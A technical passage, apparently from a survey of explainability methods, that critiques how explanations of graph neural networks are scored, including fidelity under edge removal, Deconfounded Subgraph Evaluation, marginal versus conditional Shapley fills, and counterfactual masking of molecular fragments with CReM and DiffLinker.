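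EGS measures whether an explanation identifies a stable cause of the label, so it doesn't fix the removal test. Suppose a model predicts toxicity from a ring that has no effect on toxicity but is common in toxic training molecules. An explainer that reports the ring is faithful to the model. But guiding a new model towards the ring would probably make the new model generalize worse, so the explainer would get a low EGS. That score would be useful to a chemist looking for real causes of toxicity, but it would mislead a developer trying to find out what is wrong with the original model.

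### Detecting the problem

The most direct check is to remove parts of the graph that the model shouldn't need. On artificial data, a tester can delete edges outside the pattern that determines the label. If accuracy falls, the removal itself is probably disturbing the model. Amara and colleagues found such a drop on both MUTAG and BA-HouseGrid, and fine-tuning eliminated it on both.

When nobody knows which parts are irrelevant, the tester can delete a random 5% and then 10% of the edges and measure accuracy each time. If accuracy hardly changes, small removals are probably safe. Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary fidelity was usually adequate for text classifiers that passed this kind of check. A large drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because random deletions also remove some of the evidence. Passing the check at 10% doesn't justify using an ordinary Fid− that removes 90%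 of the graph.

A tester can also compare the altered graphs with the training graphs by size, node degrees and number of separate pieces, and check molecules for impossible valencies. In their work on Robust Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues trained an autoencoder on graphs from BA-2Motifs and found that explanation subgraphs and their complements were clearly separate from intact graphs, while graphs missing only 10% of the explanation overlapped with them. The autoencoder's only input was which nodes were connected. Amara and colleagues instead compared the vectors that the GNN computes for intact and altered graphs, which gives a better idea of what is unusual for that model.

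Reporting results separately for each class also helps, because an average would hide a model's tendency to assign small fragments to one class.

Finally, the tester can vary the amount of removal. On Tree-Cycles, the robust Fid+ ranked explanations well at $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, but above about 0.2 its correlation with distance from the true pattern became positive, so worse explanations tended to get better scores. If two explainers swap ranks as $\alpha_1$ rises, one possible reason is that removal has created graphs unlike the training data. Another is that one explainer is better at identifying the few most important edges, while the other finds more of the important edges overall.

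### Which repair fits which question

| What the tester wants to know | Suitable test | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Does this finished model depend on the explanation? | Robust Fid+ | Running the model |
| Does its prediction survive changes to the rest of the graph? | Robust Fid− or SimOAR | Running the model |
| Which explainer is better, if even light removal disrupts the model? | F-Fidelity | Fine-tuning a copy once |
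| Do the top-ranked edges contain information that a model can't find elsewhere? | GInX-Eval | Fine-tuning for each explainer and each share of edges |
| Does the explainer find patterns that still predict the label in different data? | EGS | Training new models |

For a claim about a finished model, the first two tests are the best starting point because they leave the model unchanged. Reporting the ordinary scores next to the robust ones helps show whether the out-of-distribution problem affected the comparison. If both sets of scores favor the same explainer, it probably didn't. If they disagree and the fully altered graphs look strange, the robust scores are more trustworthy, as long as each sample removes enough edges to produce a measurable effect.

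If accuracy falls sharply when only 5% of the edges are missing, even light removal may produce graphs too unlike those the model was trained on. F-Fidelity, which tests a fine-tuned copy of the model, can still help compare explainers, but the tester should report how often the copy and the original agree on intact graphs. To keep testing the original model, the tester can replace the removed part with a plausible alternative.

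## Replacing the removed part with a plausible alternative

A replacement test fills the gap that removal leaves. The tester keeps one part of the graph as it is, fills the rest from a stated source and runs the model on the completed graph. Any single fill could be unusual, so the tester repeats this with many fills and averages the output. If $K$ is the part to keep, $z$ a fill from the source $q$, and $y$ the target class, the score is

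$$v(K) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[f(K, z)_y\right]$$

To test sufficiency, the tester keeps the explanation subgraph and fills in the rest of the graph, and the score should stay close to the model's original output. To test necessity, the tester replaces the explanation subgraph and keeps the rest, and the score should fall. The standard error of the average score is at most 0.05 with 100 fills and at most 0.07 with 50.

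The score depends on the source of the replacement as well as on the model. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* makes this explicit by defining sufficiency relative to a distribution of changes to the complement, and necessity relative to a distribution of changes to the explanation. Two testers who use different sources can get different scores for the same explanation even if neither makes a mistake.

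### Where the replacement comes from

| Source | What goes into the gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | The same value every time, such as zero or the average | The result may hold only for that value |
| Part of another graph | A piece of a randomly chosen graph | The piece may contain evidence of its own, or fit badly |
| Marginal draw | Whatever is common in the data overall, ignoring the context | It can create combinations that never occur |
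| Conditional draw | Whatever usually accompanies the part that the tester kept | It can put back the evidence that the tester took out |

Feature zeroing uses a fixed baseline, which can make an empty explanation count as sufficient. *Zorro* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which each of four nodes holds one number, and the model predicts class 1 if the numbers add up to zero or more. If the tester keeps no nodes and sets all four to zero, the sum is zero and the model still predicts class 1. Setting one of the nodes to −1 instead makes the sum negative and changes the prediction.

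Funke and colleagues' alternative, RDT-Fidelity, named after rate-distortion theory, replaces each feature outside the explanation with a random value of that feature from the dataset. They repeated this 100 times for each explanation and reported the share of trials that left the predicted class unchanged, testing 300 nodes from each of three citation networks. They compared GNNExplainer with PGM-Explainer, which fits a simple probabilistic model to the effects of random changes. For a GCN on the Cora network, both methods preserved 89% of predictions when the features outside the explanation were set to zero. With random values, GNNExplainer scored 0.71 and PGM-Explainer 0.84, so their tie depended on using zeros. Random replacement still needs a control, because even an empty explanation, which keeps no features, scored 0.42 for a GIN on the PubMed network.

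RDT-Fidelity draws each replacement value separately, so two features that always occur together in the data may not occur together in the replacement. Taking all the replacement values from one real example preserves the relationships among them, but not their relationships with the values the tester kept. RDT-Fidelity also leaves the graph's connections unchanged, so it tests the influence of features but not of the graph's structure.

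A tester can replace removed structure with part of another graph. *MixupExplainer* (2023) does this while training an explainer. It uses a few random edges to connect the explanation subgraph of one graph to the part of a second, randomly chosen graph that seems irrelevant to the label. This requires a mask marking the irrelevant part of the second graph. If the mask is wrong, the replacement adds evidence for some other class. The medoid substitution in the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues also uses real data, but takes its values from a typical example of another class.

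If a tester cuts a group off a ring in a molecule, for example, they can choose its replacement with a marginal draw, which weights each group by how common it is in the whole dataset, or a conditional draw, which weights each group by how common it is next to such a ring. Conditional draws look more realistic, and the best-known replacement test for GNNs uses them.

### Deconfounded Subgraph Evaluation

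Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, begin with a graph that contains a house-shaped pattern. A GNN correctly classified the full graph as "house". It assigned that class a probability of 0.21 when it received only the house, but 0.70 when it received a different subgraph with less of the relevant evidence. A test that keeps only the selected subgraph would therefore give a higher score to the worse explanation.

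Wu and colleagues attribute this to confounding. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which can make them move together even if neither affects the other. Their causal diagram has four variables: the full graph $G$, the explanation subgraph $G_s$, the model's output $Y$, and an unobserved "distribution shift" $D$. The arrows are

$$G \rightarrow G_s \leftarrow D, \qquad G_s \rightarrow Y \leftarrow D$$

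According to this diagram, $D$ affects both which subgraph the model receives and what the model outputs, so comparing subgraphs with outputs mixes the subgraph's effect with that of $D$. $D$ can't be measured, so a tester can't correct for it directly.

The proposed solution is the front-door adjustment, a technique from causal inference for estimating an effect despite a hidden confounder. It works if the whole effect passes through an intermediate variable that the confounder doesn't influence directly. A common textbook example supposes that smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs. Researchers can then estimate how smoking affects tar and how tar affects cancer, and combine the two, even if some unknown gene affects both smoking and cancer. In Deconfounded Subgraph Evaluation (DSE), the intermediate variable is a completed graph $G_s^*$, which contains the subgraph and a plausible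 surrounding:

$$G_s \rightarrow G_s^* \rightarrow Y$$

The effect of a particular subgraph $g_s$ is then

$$P(Y \mid do(G_s = g_s)) = \sum_{g^*} P(g^* \mid g_s) \sum_{g'} P(Y \mid g^*, g')\, P(g')$$

- $P(g^* \mid g_s)$ is the probability that the generator completes $g_s$ as the graph $g^*$.
- $P(Y \mid g^*, g')$ is the probability that the model predicts the class $Y$ for $g^*$, when the subgraph was $g'$.
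- $P(g')$ is how common the subgraph $g'$ is overall.

The inner sum estimates the effect of a completed graph on the output. It averages over every subgraph that could have been the starting point, which is meant to cancel the influence of $D$. The outer sum averages over the possible completions of $g_s$. For a necessity test, Wu and colleagues apply the same formula to the full graph and to the complement, and subtract the second result from the first.

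The completed graphs come from a variational graph autoencoder, the kind of network that OAR uses to recognize strange graphs. Here the encoder computes the node vectors from both the full graph and the subgraph. The vectors are partly random, so the same subgraph can get different completions, which can include edges that the original graph didn't have. The generator is trained to reconstruct missing edges, to give similar vectors to graphs of the same class, and to fool a second network that learns to tell generated graphs from real ones.

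### How well DSE ranked explainers

Wu and colleagues ranked six explainers by ordinary keep-only scores and again by DSE, then compared each ranking with a reference. For TR3 and the digit graphs, the reference was precision, the share of an explainer's selected edges that belong to the known pattern. For sentences from movie reviews, the reference came from 70 volunteers who chose the best explanations. The table shows the rank correlation with the reference.

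| Dataset | Keeping only the subgraph | DSE |
|---|---|---|
| TR3 | 0.011 | 0.943 |
| MNIST superpixels (digits) | −0.142 | 0.943 |
| Graph-SST2 (sentences) | 0.657 | 0.714 |

With six explainers, a correlation of 0.943 means that one adjacent pair in the ranking has swapped places. The gains on the first two datasets are therefore large, but the gain on Graph-SST2 is the smallest possible for a ranking of six.

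Despite the near-perfect ranking on the digits, the six explainers' DSE scores differed by only 1.5 percentage points. They ranged from 10.8% to 12.3%, and guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so the model could hardly recognize the completed graphs. Completion helped more when the subgraph was the correct explanation. On TR3, the score was 0.96 for intact graphs, 0.44 for the correct subgraph alone and 0.60 after completion. On the digits, these scores were 0.98, 0.41 and 0.55. The generator therefore recovered about a third of the loss on TR3 and a quarter on the digits.

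Wu and colleagues describe two limits of the generator. Because it learns only from a limited training set, some of its completed sentences are ungrammatical. It also adds edges only between nodes already in the explanation subgraph, so it can't supply a missing word or atom.

Because the encoder receives the full graph, information about the removed part could also reach the completed graph and raise the score of a poor explanation. Such a leak can't fully explain the scores, because in three TR3 examples the score rose as the subgraph included more of the correct pattern. Giving the encoder only the subgraph would rule out the leak.

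DSE did less well in a later test of OAR by Fang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on DSE. The test used a partly different set of explainers. The figures are again the shares of explainer pairs put in the right order, where chance would give 0.5.

| Dataset | Ordinary removal | DSE |
|---|---|---|
| BA3 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| TR3 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Digits | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.73 | 0.67 |

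DSE did better on one dataset and worse on two, each time by one or two of the 15 pairs. It took about 14 times as long per graph on Mutagenicity, but still less than 2 milliseconds.

### Is distribution shift a confounder?

Confounding isn't a problem when testing a trained GNN, because the tester chooses the input graph and, with the weights fixed, the output depends only on that graph. In medicine, researchers often can't control who gets a treatment. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the drug can look deadly because illness affects both who takes it and who dies. A tester who gives the model a bare house is already intervening, and the resulting 0.21 is the effect of that intervention.

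In an appendix, Wu and colleagues explain that $D$ combines the training data, the model's weights and the explainer. These vary across training runs, and different weights can change both the subgraph that an explainer selects and the model's output. A study that pooled subgraphs and outputs from many networks might have to correct for this. For one trained network and one explainer, however, all three are constant, so they can't make the subgraph and the output vary together.

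The score of 0.21 is misleading for the same reason as the bare cycle's bad Fid−. Neither measures how much the pattern matters in a normal graph, which is what the tester wanted to know. Completing the graph is a sensible response because it is closer to the intervention the tester had in mind, and this justification doesn't require an argument about confounding.

The front-door formula also turns out to be simpler than it looks. The model receives only the completed graph $g^*$, so its output is the same whichever subgraph $g'$ was the starting point. $P(Y \mid g^*, g')$ is therefore equal to $f(g^*)_y$ for every $g'$. Since the probabilities $P(g')$ add up to 1, the inner sum is just $f(g^*)_y$, and the formula reduces to

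$$P(Y = y \mid do(G_s = g_s)) = \sum_{g^*} P(g^* \mid g_s)\, f(g^*)_y$$

The score is the model's average output over replacements generated conditionally on the rest of the graph. For example, suppose the generator produces one replacement 75% of the time and another 25% of the time, and the model gives the target class a probability of 0.9 with the first and 0.5 with the second. The score is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80, regardless of how common other subgraphs are.

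Wu and colleagues argue that this simple average, which an image method called FIDO uses, is biased because it weights each possible $g'$ by its probability given $g^*$ instead of its overall probability. But the choice of weights makes no difference when all the terms are equal. Their correction can also cause an error, because it divides by the probability of $g'$ given $g^*$, which is zero for any subgraph that $g^*$ doesn't contain. If a program skips those terms, the remaining weights add up to less than 1, and the score comes out too low.

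DSE is therefore a conditional replacement test, and its score depends on what the generator puts in place of the removed part. Researchers had already disagreed about whether such a test measures the right thing.

### An example with two features

Suppose features $A$ and $B$ are each 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and they are equal in 90% of cases. The model outputs the value of $A$ and does not use $B$. In the case to explain, both features are 1, so the output is 1. A marginal fill sets $A$ to 1 in half of the draws. A conditional fill samples $A$ given that $B$ is 1, so it sets $A$ to 1 in 90% of the draws.

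| Features kept | Features filled | Average output, marginal fills | Average output, conditional fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | $B$ | 1 | 1 |
| $B$ | $A$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| None | $A$ and $B$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Replacing $A$ lowers the output by 0.5 on average with marginal fills but by only 0.1 with conditional fills, which make the only feature the model uses look almost unnecessary. The same calculation also tests whether $B$ is a sufficient explanation. Keeping only $B$ and filling $A$ conditionally preserves 0.9 of the output, so this wrong explanation passes the test. With marginal fills, keeping $B$ is no better than keeping nothing.

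Conditional fills still rank the two features correctly. $A$ scores higher than $B$ on both sufficiency (1 versus 0.9) and necessity (0.1 versus 0). But readers could mistake the 0.9 by itself for evidence that the model relies on $B$, and in some comparisons a little noise could reverse such a small difference.

Fang and colleagues describe the same problem with their example of the mutagenic amino group and the harmless chlorine. In the Mutagenicity dataset, they write, molecules with the chlorine always contain the amino group. A generator that has learned this tends to add an amino group whenever the tester keeps only the chlorine. The model then predicts "mutagenic", and the test attributes that prediction to the chlorine.

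### The case for marginal fills

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for marginal fills in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, using a more extreme version of this example in which the second feature is a perfect copy of the first. They calculate Shapley values, which require an output for every subset of features and so a way to fill in the rest. The output of 1 is 0.5 above average. With conditional fills, each feature gets half of that difference, 0.25, although the model ignores one of them. With marginal fills, the feature that the model uses gets 0.5 and the copy gets zero. In the 90% version, the conditional values are 0.3 for $A$ and 0.2 for $B$.

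The argument behind the example is causal. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real properties of an object from the numbers that somebody enters into the model. In the world, $A$ and $B$ may go together because they have a common cause. Inside the computer, a tester can change the number for $A$ and leave the number for $B$ alone. The numbers are the causes of the output, whatever the causal relations among the real properties. Setting the features in $K$ to chosen values therefore tells the tester nothing new about the other features, which keep their usual distribution:

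$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_K = x_K)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_K, X_{\text{rest}})]$$

The right-hand side is the average over marginal fills. The features in $X_{\text{rest}}$ keep their relationships with each other and lose only their connection to $X_K$.

In numerical tests by Janzing and colleagues on linear models, marginal fills also came closer to the correct attributions. This result was almost guaranteed, so it adds little to the argument. They defined a feature's correct attribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is exactly what Shapley values with marginal fills are for a linear model.

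### The case for conditional fills

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) reply in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that marginal fills bring back the out-of-distribution problem. In the example with $A$ and $B$, only 10% of real cases with $B = 1$ have $A = 0$, but half of the marginal fills do. These rare combinations do no harm if the model simply outputs $A$, but a neural network may behave erratically on them.

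Their clearest evidence is an artificial dataset for detecting outliers. Each normal example has 20 features that are all close to 0 or all close to 1. In an outlier, the first five are close to the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should give its five highest scores to the first five features. With marginal fills, a quarter of the explanations failed this check when the data had almost no noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. Explanations with conditional fills failed far less often. Marginal fills combine features from different examples, which creates new outliers that the model then detects. An outlier detector is the worst case for marginal fills because it is trained to respond to unusual combinations, but the same problem would apply to a GNN that detects anomalies in a network.

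Frye and colleagues also show that marginal scores can hide a bias. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then fine-tuned it with a penalty for any change in output when they switched the entry for sex. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. The marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores were similar for both networks.

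These two scores are compatible. The penalty trained the network to ignore the entry for sex, so a marginal score of zero is correct. The network can still treat men and women differently by using other entries that reveal a person's sex, and the conditional score reflects this. An auditor looking for discrimination therefore needs the conditional score, while a developer who wants to know which inputs the network responds to needs the marginal one.

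Another result in the same paper, which Frye and colleagues count in favor of conditional fills, is a warning for anyone testing faithfulness. If a model predicts the true probability of each label, the conditional score of a set of features is

$$v(K) = p(y \mid x_K)$$

Conditional replacement measures how well the remaining features predict the label in the data, and the result contains no information about how the model works. In data from a survey of drug use, for example, conditional Shapley values for one model closely matched those from retraining a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features. Conditional replacement therefore shares the main limitation of retraining tests such as GInX-Eval.

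### Which one to use

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that both kinds of fill are legitimate and that the choice depends on the purpose. They call marginal fills "interventional" and conditional fills "observational". In one experiment, they trained a model on loan data and ranked each applicant's features by both methods. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they followed the marginal ranking. In another experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and explained a linear model that used only a few genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 because it also gave credit to genes that the model ignored but that were correlated with genes it used.

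The loan result was almost guaranteed, since marginal scores measure the effect of changing one input at a time. The gene result is more informative. It shows that an explanation can be useful to a biologist precisely because it departs from the model. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict mortality without giving it body mass index. Conditional scores still assigned importance to body mass index, which is correlated with features the model did use. That could be a helpful clue about health, but it wrongly implies that the model used body mass index.

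*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. It also lists Frye and colleagues among the supporters of interventional scores, although they argue for the opposite, so it's safer to check how a paper replaces the removed part than to rely on the label.

Marginal fills suit a faithfulness test because the test is about the model. They are trustworthy only if the model behaves sensibly on the completed graphs, which is a demanding requirement for graphs. For example, a random group put in place of a nitro group may need two bonds where the molecule has room for one. The tester can deal with this by choosing only among groups that fit the gap, without regard to the rest of the molecule. This satisfies the valency rules while breaking the statistical link between the group and a nearby ring. The fragment replacement approach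 of Janisiów and colleagues depends on choices of this kind.

If only a conditional generator is available, the tester can separate the fills that restored the original part from those that changed it. In the example, 90% of conditional fills set $A$ back to 1 and leave the output at 1. The other 10% set $A$ to 0, and the output falls to 0. Because $B$ is 1 throughout, comparing the two groups shows that the model depends on $A$, and the comparison uses only combinations that occur in the data. This dependence is hard to see from the average drop of 0.1, which combines the size of the effect with how often the fill changed $A$. Reporting the share of fills that restored the original part would let a reader separate the two.

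This comparison needs enough fills in which $A$ changes and $B$ does not. If the two are always equal, as in the version with a perfect copy, the data contain no such cases. A model that uses $A$ and a model that uses $B$ then give identical outputs on every realistic input, and Frye and colleagues see no reason to explain them differently. The difference matters to a developer as soon as new data break the link between $A$ and $B$. To find out in advance which one the model uses, the tester has to try a combination absent from its training data and accept some uncertainty about what the output means.

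## Counterfactual masking: replacing fragments of molecules

In a molecule, a plausible replacement is another chemical group that fits into the same gap. Janisiów and colleagues built a test on this idea and called it counterfactual masking. It hides part of a molecule by swapping in several alternatives:

1. Run an explainer and mark the most important atoms.
2. Cut these atoms out, along with their bonds. If they form several separate groups, each group leaves its own gap. The rest of the molecule is the context.
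3. Record the attachment points, which are the atoms in the context that have lost a bond to a removed atom.
4. Fill the gaps with a generator that receives the context and the attachment points. Repeat this to get many complete molecules.
5. Run the GNN on all of them and subtract the average output from the original prediction.

If $C$ is the context, $A$ the attachment points and $x_1, \ldots, x_M$ the completed molecules, the result is

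$$\Delta = f(G) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f(x_m), \qquad x_m \sim p(x \mid C, A)$$

Janisiów and colleagues illustrate this with a molecule that the model rates as 95% likely to be active. Zeroing the features of the important fragment lowers the prediction to 90%, a drop of 5 points. Replacing the fragment in three different ways gives predictions of 80%, 15% and 25%, which average 40%, a drop of 55 points. A chemist can also compare the replacement that scored 80% with the two that scored much lower, and form a guess about what the model responds to.

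The generator conditions its replacements on the context, so averaging over them can understate how much the model relies on the removed part. The size of this error depends on how much of the context the generator uses.

### CReM and DiffLinker

Janisiów and colleagues tried two generators. The first was *CReM* ("chemically reasonable mutations"). To build it, Polishchuk (2020) broke about 1.56 million compounds from ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, into fragments by cutting up to four single bonds outside rings. The program stores each fragment with its surroundings, the atoms within a chosen number of bonds of the attachment points. It treats two fragments as interchangeable if both occur in the same surroundings in known compounds. Swapping such fragments always produces a chemically valid molecule, and a chemist could probably synthesize it.

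The chosen number of bonds, called the context radius, determines how conditional the fills are. CReM can distinguish most functional groups at a radius of 3, but at a smaller radius it may not distinguish an amide from an amine. Atoms beyond the radius don't affect the choice of fill, so CReM with a small radius comes close to a marginal fill restricted to groups that fit, which suits a test of faithfulness.

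A larger radius allows fewer replacements. *Expanding accessible chemical space for fragment-based enumeration by orders of magnitude* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used CReM to replace a side group on an inhibitor of the enzyme CDK2 and generated 458,401 molecules at a radius of 1, 91,736 at a radius of 2 and 2,470 at a radius of 3.

CReM can't replace part of a ring. If an explainer marks one atom in a six-membered ring, CReM replaces all six, and the test measures the effect of replacing the whole ring. CReM can therefore replace very different amounts of the molecule for two explainers with the same budget.

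The second generator, DiffLinker, is a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into a structure. As *A Comprehensive Review of Emerging Approaches in Machine Learning* (2024) explains, it takes molecular fragments as sets of atoms in 3D space and generates a linker between them. It chooses how many atoms the linker has and where it attaches. Janisiów and colleagues first calculated a stable 3D shape for each molecule, so that the new part would take up about as much space as the old one.

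DiffLinker can complete a partial ring. But it builds with single atoms instead of fragments from known compounds, so some of its molecules are chemically invalid or impossible to synthesize.

### The leakage experiment

If two molecules share a core and a tester masks everything else, the model should make the same prediction for both. Any difference means the masking let information through or added noise.

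To build such pairs, Janisiów and colleagues cut the molecules in a solubility dataset into fragments and searched the PubChem database for larger molecules containing each fragment, finding 52 per fragment on average. For each fragment, they picked the two larger molecules whose predicted solubilities differed most, masked the parts the two didn't share, and measured the difference in predicted solubility again. The predictions came from a three-layer GIN with mean pooling. Solubility is on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 1 is a factor of ten.

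The table shows the average difference and the share of pairs for which the method produced valid molecules. The last column comes from a set that allows one or several attachment points.

| Masking | One attachment point | Several attachment points | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.81 | 2.52 | 2.91 |
| Feature zeroing | 2.08 (100%) | 1.60 (100%) | 1.80 (100%) |
| CReM | 1.68 (88%) | 1.32 (53%) | 1.72 (65%) |
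| DiffLinker | 1.81 (67%) | 1.59 (61%) | 1.55 (65%) |

With one attachment point, zeroing closes about a quarter of the gap and CReM about 40%. Any change to the molecules would probably narrow the gap somewhat, because the researchers chose the pairs with the largest gaps, and extreme values tend to shrink when something is altered. Comparing the masking methods with each other is therefore more informative than comparing them with no masking.

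Even that comparison uses different pairs for different methods, because each average covers only the pairs for which the method worked. With one attachment point, zeroing covers all 517 pairs and CReM covers 454. Zeroing would match CReM on those 454 only if its average difference on the other 63 were about 5.0, which is unlikely, so CReM's advantage here is probably real. With several attachment points, CReM covers only 341 of 638 pairs. Zeroing would match it on those pairs if its average on the rest were 1.92, not far above its overall average of 1.60. CReM's apparent lead could therefore come entirely from skipping difficult molecules. Scoring zeroing on only the pairs CReM covers would test this.

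It's also surprising that CReM's difference is as large as 1.68. In the appendix to their preprint, Janisiów and colleagues explain that, for each pair in the first column, the unshared parts attach to the same atom of the core. Removing them leaves the same context and attachment point in both molecules. A generator that used only these would draw replacements for both molecules from the same distribution, and with enough draws the two averages would agree.

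The gap may be due to too few draws. If the predictions for individual replacements have a standard deviation of 1.5, two single draws differ by about 1.7 on average, while two averages of 100 draws differ by about 0.17. Or the generator may be using the size of the removed part. DiffLinker's replacements fill a similar space by design, and CReM lets the user limit the size of the new fragment. Size can affect solubility, so matching it would reveal information that the masking is supposed to hide.

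Zeroing seems to have a different problem. The preprint's histograms show that it brought the difference close to zero for many pairs but left a long tail, and made the difference larger for some pairs. Erratic output on unfamiliar input is a more likely reason for the increase than leaked information alone. The model encodes an atom's element by setting one entry to 1 and the others to 0, so an atom with only zeros never occurs in the training data. Replacing fragments, especially with CReM, also kept the network's internal vectors closer to those for ordinary test molecules than zeroing did.

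### Scoring explainers by the direction of change

Janisiów and colleagues then used the three kinds of masking to compare explainers. Three of their five datasets classify compounds by whether they inhibit CYP2D6 or CYP3A4, two enzymes that metabolize drugs, or block hERG, a channel in heart cells. The other two concern solubility and lipophilicity, which is how readily a compound dissolves in fat. For each dataset they trained 18 models, using six architectures (five versions of GIN and one GAT) and three random splits of the data.

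For each of 300 test molecules, an explainer picked the 10% of atoms that most increased the prediction and, separately, the 10% that most decreased it. Masking the first set should lower the prediction and masking the second should raise it. The consistency score is the percentage of masked molecules for which the prediction moved the expected way, whatever the size of the change. The score expected by chance is 50%. The table shows the range across the five datasets.

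| Explainer | Feature zeroing | CReM | DiffLinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 76–84% | 63–76% | 54–59% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70–84% | 52–68% | 53–54% |
| GNNExplainer | 55–62% | 52–60% | 51–52% |
| Saliency | 52–63% | 49–53% | 49–52% |
| Random atoms | 50% | 49–50% | 50% |

These figures are averages over models and over the two directions, and the individual results vary widely. Grad-CAM's standard deviation was 10 to 21 points with CReM and 13 to 23 points with zeroing.

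The scores for random atoms vary far more than chance would explain. With 300 molecules, chance alone would give a score of 50% a standard deviation of about 3 points. The reported standard deviations were 16 to 30 points with zeroing, 13 to 28 with CReM and 24 to 39 with DiffLinker, probably because masking pushes predictions in one direction whichever atoms it hides. If masking lowered the prediction for 85% of molecules, random atoms labelled "increasing" would score 85% and those labelled "decreasing" would score 15%. The average would be exactly 50%, with a standard deviation of 35 points.

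If so, DiffLinker's replacements shifted predictions so strongly that the choice of atoms hardly mattered, which would explain why no explainer got above 59%. A tester can check this by reporting the two directions separately and comparing each with the result for random atoms in the same direction.

### Inflated scores or a weaker test

Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients score much higher with zeroing than with CReM replacement. Either zeroing inflated their scores or replacement made the test less sensitive. Janisiów and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because zeroing leaves the graph's structure in place and so may leak information.

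It isn't obvious why leakage would raise this particular score. If the model can still infer something about the hidden atoms, masking them should change its output less, but a smaller change is no more likely than a larger one to go in the expected direction.

Zeroing may inflate the scores of Integrated Gradients in particular, because the method often uses a baseline of all zeros and is then tested on an intervention close to the one it was built from. Di Mauro and colleagues found that this kind of match usually helped when Integrated Gradients ranked edges. The results here fit that pattern. Averaged over the five datasets, Integrated Gradients' lead over chance fell from 28 points with zeroing to 8 with CReM, while Grad-CAM's fell only from 30 to 21. If the test had simply become less sensitive, both leads would have shrunk by about the same proportion.

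But CReM may also have put Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage. Grad-CAM scores node vectors from a late layer, which mix information from neighboring atoms, so its top atoms tend to lie together. In the examples in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (Musiał, Zieliński and Danel, 2025), Integrated Gradients and other existing explainers often highlighted scattered atoms. Scattered atoms leave more gaps, and if any atom in a ring is marked, the whole ring is replaced. The replacement then changes many atoms that the explainer didn't select, including some that push the prediction in the opposite direction.

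Replacement also makes a perfect score harder to reach, even for a correct explanation. If a group raises the prediction but 30% of its possible replacements raise it more, replacing the group will lower the prediction only 70% of the time. Zeroing doesn't add another group that could raise the prediction.

Tests with known answers don't settle the question either. Musiał and colleagues trained GINs to detect particular atoms and structures, then measured how well each explainer ranked the correct atoms above the rest, where 0.5 is chance. Integrated Gradients scored 1.00 for halogens, phosphorus and boron, 0.84 for a ring structure called indole, and 0.34 and 0.36 on two tasks about counting rings or the atoms in them. Since Integrated Gradients can find the right atoms, its 52% on CYP2D6 with CReM may reflect a weakness of the test, or the CYP2D6 models may rely on larger structures, which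 it handles less well.

GNNExplainer scored between 0.49 and 0.54 on all of these tasks. But in the benchmark by Janisiów and colleagues, it beat Integrated Gradients on three of the five datasets with CReM. GNNExplainer's masks don't show whether an atom raises or lowers the prediction, so the researchers used Grad-CAM to determine the direction. Some of GNNExplainer's apparent success may therefore be due to Grad-CAM.

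Grad-CAM did best on four of the five datasets with CReM and was well above chance on all of them, so its success doesn't depend on zeroing. But we can't tell how much of the drop between the two columns is inflation and how much is lost sensitivity. The caption in the published version of the paper (AAAI 2026) accordingly compares explainers only within one masking method. The preprint has the same scores, but in its caption a higher score means a better combination of explainer and masking method. By that reading, zeroing would be the best of the three, although the leakage experiment suggests otherwise.

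### A filter that uses the explainer under test

Before calculating consistency, Janisiów and colleagues ran the explainer again on each masked molecule. They discarded the molecule if the explainer scored the new atoms as pushing the prediction in the same direction as the old ones, but more strongly. They aimed to keep only molecules in which the masking had weakened or reversed the original influence.

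This filter addresses replacements that are stronger than the original, but it lets the explainer influence which replacements count. Suppose an explainer marks a group as raising the prediction, and the tester tries ten replacements. The prediction falls with six and rises with four, for a consistency of 60%. If the explainer scores three of those four as stronger than the original, the filter discards them, and the consistency becomes six out of seven, or 86%. A second explainer might mark the same group in the original molecule but score the new atoms at random. The filter would then discard replacements regardless of their effect, so the expected consistency would stay at about 60%, even though both explainers gave the same explanation for the original molecule.

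With the filter, the benchmark tests whether an explainer correctly identifies which of two groups contributes more in the same place. This is reasonable to measure, but it's different from testing one explanation of one molecule. A tester who wants to test single explanations should also report the unfiltered score and the share of molecules that each explainer's filter removed.

The filter may also affect the masking methods differently. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives a score of exactly zero to any atom whose features are all zero, so the filter would never remove a zeroed molecule but could remove many of the replacements.

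### Failed replacements and computing cost

CReM has trouble filling gaps with more than two attachment points. For the same CDK2 inhibitor, at a radius of 3, Hu and colleagues found 2,470 replacements for a side group but only 167 for a central part with several attachment points.

The generator's failures matter most if they depend on the explainer. An explainer that picks compact side groups will get a score for nearly every molecule, while one that picks scattered atoms will get a score only for those where the generator succeeded. A fair comparison uses only the molecules where the generator succeeded for every explainer and reports how many failed for each.

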